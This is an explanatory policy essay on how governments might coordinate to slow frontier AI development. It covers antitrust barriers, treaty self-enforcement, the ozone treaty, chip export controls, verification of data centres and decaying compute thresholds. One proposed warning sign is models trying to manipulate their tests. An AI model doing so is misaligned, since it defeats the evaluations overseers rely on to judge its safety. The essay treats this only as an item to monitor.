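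*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues against giving up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. It argues that the resulting lead wouldn't last because AI capabilities spread quickly, and cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. It also argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that unsafe AI would make even a leading country less secure. The point about short leads partly supports both sides, because a short lead is a poor reason to abandon safety but also leaves a country little time to be careful alone. The claim that clear rules help innovation is plausible for rules like California's, but much less so for a cap on research.

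At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation. In his third step, Amodei calls for cooperation with China on safety while keeping American export controls. Chinese leaders could see this as a request to accept second place. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed the employees' statement, said that controlling the pace "works only if it is done internationally".

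### Why companies can't simply agree

Leading AI companies that don't want to slow down alone could agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. A promise by several companies to delay their next models could look like an agreement to limit output. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

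Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Court did not accept that a danger to the public could justify suppressing competition.

Antitrust authorities have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors, since companies can also agree to be less careful. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, so that none of them would have to install the equipment before the others. The companies settled without admitting guilt. A regulator that let AI companies coordinate on speed would have to make sure they didn't also agree to do as little as possible for safety.

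A company can still slow down on its own, as Anthropic did. Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, and they can also propose common limits in public. In late 2026 Pachocki suggested limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and falls as models improve. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements made after pretraining.

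Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other limits, partly because developers could cheat. A model that never used the letter Z, for example, would predict ordinary text worse and so appear less advanced, but could be just as capable. If a government imposed the limit by law, companies wouldn't need to agree with each other, but the government would still need a measure that was harder to manipulate.

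## What it would take to bind every developer

A limit written into American law wouldn't bind a Chinese company. A rule that covered every developer would need governments to join and stay in, leverage over the countries that refused, and checks that rivals could trust. It would also have to keep up with changes in the technology.

### Why states stay out of treaties

No court or police force can make a state join a treaty, and a state that has joined can usually leave by giving notice. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett therefore argues that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must do better by staying in and complying than by leaving. He compares the problem to the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

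A treaty may attract few states. Suppose, for example, that each of 100 countries can give up 10 units to take a precaution that gives every country, itself included, 3 units. If all of them take it, each gains 290. A country that acts alone loses 7, so without a treaty no country acts.

Four countries could agree to act together, since each would then receive 12 and give up 10. None of them would leave, because if one did, the other three would no longer find the precaution worthwhile and would stop too. But a fifth country wouldn't join, because it already receives 12 without giving anything up, and joining would leave it with only 5, after receiving 15 and giving up 10. The treaty therefore stops at four members and achieves 4% of the possible gain.

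If the benefit to each country is only 0.15, the same reasoning gives a treaty with 67 members, which achieves two thirds of a much smaller possible gain. This fits what Barrett calls a depressing result, that cooperation is often hardest when there is most to gain from it. When everyone stands to gain a lot, each country is strongly tempted to leave the effort to others, and only a stiff penalty would remove that temptation. Stiff penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them, so a country thinking of staying out may not believe they would be imposed.

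Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that 200 countries can sustain full cooperation on some problems, while on others even three are too many. Near-universal membership doesn't prove that a treaty works. Negotiators can get every country to sign a treaty that asks very little, which Barrett calls "broad but shallow", and members will comply because they have hardly anything to do.

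### How the ozone treaty reached everyone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a treaty with both wide membership and demanding obligations. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The harm is shared, since a tonne of these chemicals does the same damage whichever country releases it. The Protocol has 198 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

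The Montreal Protocol used trade to make staying out expensive. Its trade provisions, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to stop importing the first group of controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also had to ban non-members' products that contained the chemicals. A non-member could avoid these bans by proving that it followed the rules anyway.

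Trade limits can make joining a treaty worthwhile once enough other countries have joined. In the earlier example of 100 countries with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 10, a country that joins loses 7 on its own precaution. If members refuse to trade with non-members, joining also opens trade with the members and closes trade with the outsiders. If trade between any two countries is worth 0.2 to each, the net gain in trade exceeds 7 once more than 67 other countries have joined, and every remaining country wants to join. Below that number, members want to leave. A treaty like this therefore needs a large group to start together, and the Montreal Protocol took effect only after countries with at least two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

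Developing countries, which had the least reason to care, got a grace period before their limits began, and from 1990 a fund financed mainly by richer members covered their extra costs. The fund has given $4.5 billion in grants to 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Barrett doubts that payments alone could have held the treaty together, because somebody would still have had to make the rich countries pay. He thinks the payments mattered partly because they made the trade threat fair. Without them, it would have been hard to justify punishing a poor country for failing to buy equipment it couldn't afford.

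The fund's members still argue over who pays. The budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million, which several donors complained was far more than countries needed. In November 2026 the members approved $695 million for the next three years (EcoPortal, *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares*, 2026), although their technical panel had initially estimated that those years would require $1.28 to $1.76 billion.

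The same threat that led countries to join has helped keep them compliant. When Russia warned in the 1990s that it would miss its targets, other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett writes that this worked. In November 2025 the members suspended a party's trading rights for the first time, ending North Korea's legal trade in one class of chemicals.

Could AI have a treaty like this? Barrett warns against copying the Protocol without asking why its threats were credible. Members that cut production expected to lose business to outsiders, so they had a reason to ban trade with outsiders and protect their own industries. The bans were also easier to enforce because they covered a short list of chemicals that customs officers could identify. Enforcing similar bans for greenhouse gases would be much harder, because making almost any product emits them and nobody can work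 out the emissions behind each traded good.

AI resembles both cases. Advanced chips, like ozone-destroying chemicals, are specific products made in a small number of factories. Products made with AI are more like carbon, since a drug, a car design or a piece of software can depend on a forbidden model without showing it. The ozone negotiators planned for a similar problem with goods made using the chemicals but not containing them, but members never had to restrict trade in those goods.

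### Rules that travel with trade

Some rules spread without a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called one version of this the Brussels effect, after the seat of the European Union. It happens when a large market sets strict rules, has the officials to enforce them, and applies them to customers who won't move elsewhere. A foreign company that finds it cheaper to make one version of its product than two will then follow the strict rules everywhere. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives Europe's data protection law as the clearest example, with effects on company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries.

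AI companies have a strong reason to make only one version of a model, because training it is the expensive part. A European requirement about training or testing is therefore likely to benefit users elsewhere. Requirements about the finished product should spread less, because a company can switch a feature off in one country, as Apple did with its encrypted storage in Britain. A government also can't use market access to bind a developer that doesn't want to sell, such as an army or a company that keeps its best model for its own researchers.

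Trager and colleagues propose that governments organise this pressure through a new International AI Organization, which would set minimum standards and certify countries that enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to them. To be certified, a country might have to write these trade restrictions into law.

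That last condition addresses Barrett's worry about credibility. Punishing a violator normally requires several governments to find the political will at the same time, and each would rather leave it to the others. Restrictions already in domestic law apply unless a government acts to stop them. But one departure can lead to others, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement might weaken or collapse if a country with a key market left.

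Aviation already works somewhat like this. A United Nations agency audits whether governments supervise their airlines properly, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if its government falls short. The shipping and anti-money-laundering regimes use similar audits. In these cases, though, an unsafe operator wants to land, dock or move money in the countries that set the standards, and inspectors can examine the aeroplane. Proving that no uncertified AI went into an imported product would be more like the carbon problem.

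The proposal also leaves out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues think civilian rules are easier to agree on and should come first. That is probably right, but it means the plan as written would not bind every developer.

### Chips as a chokepoint

Being unable to buy advanced chips hinders a country whether or not it wants to sell anything, which is the main reason chips are the usual candidate for a chokepoint in AI. Algorithms and data can be copied, and researchers can change employers, but chips are physical, and only a handful of companies can design the best ones, manufacture them or build the machines used to make them. The most important of these companies are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

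Training a leading model also takes a lot of chips. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can do roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training. At that speed, reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would use around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid American limits on chip exports by renting computing in another country. Parekh cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. A new American rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions in this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American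 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Data centres that already supply such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

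"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The limit equals about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count together towards it. A Chinese customer that stayed just below the limit would need about ten years to do 10^26 operations. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

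The same rule formally abolished most of a January 2025 regulation that the government had never enforced. That regulation would have created worldwide licensing tiers and controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Without such a control, the chokepoint limits building models much more effectively than using them. As Trager and colleagues note, running a model takes far less computing than training it, so a country that obtains a finished model can do a lot with few chips.

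A chokepoint also weakens as buyers look for other suppliers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that China began trying to build its own chip industry long before the American restrictions, and that its government has signalled it will make customers keep using Huawei's chips. The restrictions presumably strengthen that effort by guaranteeing Huawei a market. Nuclear suppliers' control over centrifuges weakened in a similar way, though it took decades.

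A chip control alone slows one group of developers and imposes no requirements on the rest. The race models give conflicting predictions about whether the leaders would use their larger lead to be more careful.

### Using chips to get an agreement

Control of chips might do more good as leverage. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries.

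For this to work, trade has to depend on China's answer. Access to chips gives China no reason to agree if the United States will restrict them, or sell them, whatever China does. American policy has moved in both directions. In late 2025 President Trump decided to let China buy more advanced chips and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, apparently got nothing in return. The November 2026 rule tightened restrictions shortly before a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, reports that the rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. That discretion makes it easier to offer concessions but harder to convince China that access will be steady.

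Carrying out the threat would also hurt the United States. American companies would lose sales, and China could respond by restricting goods that American industry needs. Barrett's objection to stiff penalties applies here, although a government that thinks the alternative is losing control of AI might well accept the harm. The offer also has to include a limit on American developers. Otherwise China would be trading its chance of catching up for chips it expects to make itself soon.

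### Checking what data centres do

Even two governments that both wanted a deal would need outsiders to verify that each was keeping its promises. Verification would start with declarations. Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing scheme in which a company, before training a large model, would tell its regulator what data, methods and chips it planned to use. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would account for every chip they had bought and report customers who were training leading models. An international registry could record who owned each chip.

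Outsiders then have to check whether the declarations are true and complete. Akash Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten ways of doing this in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Some, such as satellite images, customs records and tips from whistleblowers, need no permission from the country under suspicion. Others depend on access to data centres, chip factories or developers, and the rest rely on features of the chips.

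For a declared site, sampling makes the task manageable. Suppose a company secretly uses 5% of the chips in a data centre for a forbidden training run. If inspectors examine 60 chips at random and can tell what each has been used for, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one from the run, whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. If the company uses only 1% of the chips, the inspectors need to examine about 300 for the same chance.

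The difficult part is telling what a chip has been used for. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The company would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of it to check that the fingerprints matched. This would catch a company that declared one training run and carried out another. It would require chips that even a determined government couldn't tamper with, and a way for inspectors to repeat the calculations without being able to take a copy of the model.

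A chip's location is easier to check. If the chip answers a signal from a trusted computer within a hundredth of a second, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from that computer, because nothing travels faster than light. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem nearer. Inspectors still need to know that the reply came from the right chip.

The methods are at very different stages:

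| What inspectors want to know | How they could find out | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| How many new chips a country has bought | Manufacturers' sales records, matched with serial numbers on site | Usable now, if manufacturers cooperate |
| Whether there are large undeclared data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, whistleblowers | Usable now |
| Where a chip is | Timing its replies to trusted computers | Needs secure software and testing |
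| Whether chips are training a model or serving customers | Monitors on the cables that connect them | Needs development |
| Whether a training run was the declared one | Fingerprints and repeated calculations | Needs secure chips and much more research |

Most of the methods that work now are for counting chips and finding buildings. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification, some built into chips, some using separate devices attached to the chips, and some relying on people. They expected that the layers together could eventually let states check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but many of the devices had yet to be built or tested against an opponent trying to fool them.

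Training has also become harder to recognise. Developers used to train models mostly by feeding them text, with thousands of chips constantly exchanging data. Newer methods have the model attempt problems and learn from the results. Much of that work is generating answers, which chips also do when customers use the model.

An inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to copy the technology. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets. They propose that each country's regulator oversee its companies, while the international body checks the regulator. This protects secrets well and suits countries that broadly trust each other. It seems much less suitable for the United States and China, since neither is likely to accept the other's assurance that its regulator has checked its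 companies.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) sets a lower standard. Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired a risk group at the international body against money laundering, considers perfect verification impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and to hurt the cheater enough that complying makes sense. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's computing use. If those signs showed danger arriving sooner than safeguards, specified work would slow or stop.

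This avoids having to negotiate one permanent speed limit. However, several of the warning signs are visible only inside a company, and governments would have to agree that a sign had appeared just when one of them had most to lose by admitting it. Detection would also have to be fast, since a method that reliably exposed cheating after a year might be useless between rivals a few months apart.

### Thresholds that go out of date

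Most of these designs decide whom to cover by the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to define and easier to measure than a model's abilities. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computing. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a nearly threefold drop each year, with an uncertainty range from a little under twofold to about fivefold a year.

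Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, that an agreement sets its threshold there, and that the requirement falls exactly threefold a year:

| Years after the agreement | Operations needed | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 120 |

If the requirement falls threefold a year, the threshold is ten times too high after about two years. Reaching that point takes a little over three years if the requirement falls twofold a year, and about 17 months if it falls fivefold. The American limit on renting chips weakens in the same way. The 760 H100s that would now need ten years for the job could do it in 100 days after a little more than three years of threefold annual progress.

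Verification, like coverage, would weaken over time. Satellites can find a site that uses 40 megawatts, but five years later the same capability would need only 120 chips and less than 200 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply. Chips made before the agreement, which may not be in any registry, would also become more useful each year.

Regulators can lower the threshold, as Trager and colleagues recommend. Their 2023 proposal was 10^24 operations, and if the threshold fell threefold a year to remain equivalent, it would be about 3 × 10^22 by December 2026. But each reduction brings in more developers, who are smaller and less dangerous on average until one of them reaches the forbidden ability. After enough reductions, the rule would apply to university departments and small companies, and it would become more expensive and intrusive.

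A rule needs a falling threshold when it targets a fixed ability, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon, because that ability stays just as dangerous as it gets cheaper to develop. If the aim is instead to watch whichever models are most advanced, regulators can raise the threshold as those models grow, since the older abilities are by then familiar. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

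An agreement to limit computing would probably delay some of the efficiency improvements that weaken it, because researchers discover many of them by running large experiments. To delay them further, governments would have to restrict efficiency research or its publication. They would then be trying to control ideas, as Szilard did in 1939, but with many more laboratories and no chokepoint.

A universal limit on computing therefore looks like a way to delay the technology, perhaps by several years, while people learn how to make it safe or defend against it. The limit would be a permanent barrier only if someone kept lowering it and everyone kept accepting the lower limits.

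### Enforcement between two powers and among many

Barrett sees a large difference between enforcing an agreement with two parties and enforcing one with three or more. Two countries that expect to deal with each other for a long time can each threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. In a larger group, members may prefer forgiving a violator and renegotiating to carrying out a punishment that hurts them all, and a potential violator can foresee this.

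At the moment, an agreement on the most advanced AI would depend mainly on the United States and China. Each could threaten to resume racing if the other cheated, and the threat would be believable because a country whose rival is racing usually wants to race too. The threat deters cheating only if there would still be time to catch up. If a secret project could gain a decisive advantage before anyone noticed it, the other side would have no reason to wait for proof, and suspicion alone might end the agreement.

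The two main parties could then use trade and chips to bring in everyone else, much as the superpowers once pressed their allies to give up nuclear weapons. This seems more realistic than asking nearly 200 governments to design a strict treaty together. Serious nuclear violations are referred to the United Nations Security Council, but a referral would be little use against either of the two main parties because both have a veto.

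Britain has proposed starting with a wider group. On 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

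In Barrett's terms, the compact is likely to be broad and shallow, because hardly any government objects to human control in principle and none of the compact's four subjects limits what a developer may build. It could still be useful. Shared incident reports would help governments agree on how large the danger is, and independent checks could give inspectors practice before anything depends on the results. Barrett criticised the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto climate treaty for agreeing on targets before asking what they could enforce. A compact that started with disclosure and checks would at least avoid that mistake, provided that limits and penalties followed.

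### Objections to a universal rule

Universal coverage gives a great deal of power to whoever administers it. A body that licenses large data centres and tracks every advanced chip can decide who may build AI, and its records could help a government watch or hold back its competitors. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on its board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Those countries might refuse to join otherwise. But the developers most in need of supervision would then have the most influence over it, and other countries could reasonably see the arrangement as a cartel.

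A rule that slows every developer also delays the benefits for everyone, including patients waiting for treatments that AI might help find. When a partial rule is too strict, developers outside it show what those bound by it are missing. A worldwide limit would remove that comparison. It could also delay the research needed to correct it, as the 1976 guidelines on genetic engineering did. It would therefore need a review date or a review procedure from the start.

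Secret projects are the most serious practical objection. Suppose inspectors had to account for 10 million chips with the power of an H100, which is probably fewer than exist. A hidden run of 10^26 operations would need 0.3% of them, or about 0.03% after two years of threefold annual progress. An inventory of goods traded worldwide is unlikely to be that accurate. The reward for cheating would also be larger than today, because a secret project that would now be far behind could come first if everybody else had stopped.

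Secrecy would handicap such a project, though, because its researchers couldn't read their rivals' latest work, hire openly or test their models on millions of customers. Any of them might also expose it. If secrecy stretches a one-year project to three years, others have much longer to notice it. Verification can therefore be worth having even if it would miss many small violations, as long as those violations are too small to put the violator ahead. That condition gets harder to meet every year as computing gets cheaper.

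Distrust affects all of this, since each side can read a proposal for restraint as the other's attempt to keep a lead or gain one. Wagman would seek agreement only on preventing catastrophes that neither government wants, leaving out privacy, censorship and military values, on which they won't agree. Salib would put a government that refuses at a disadvantage. Both approaches depend on each government being able to predict what the other will do after an agreement. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note of 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group describes American chip policy as pulled between making deals with China and enforcing controls strictly, and considers a middle path more likely than either. China would then have little assurance that an agreement would bring it chips, or that refusing one would reduce its supply.
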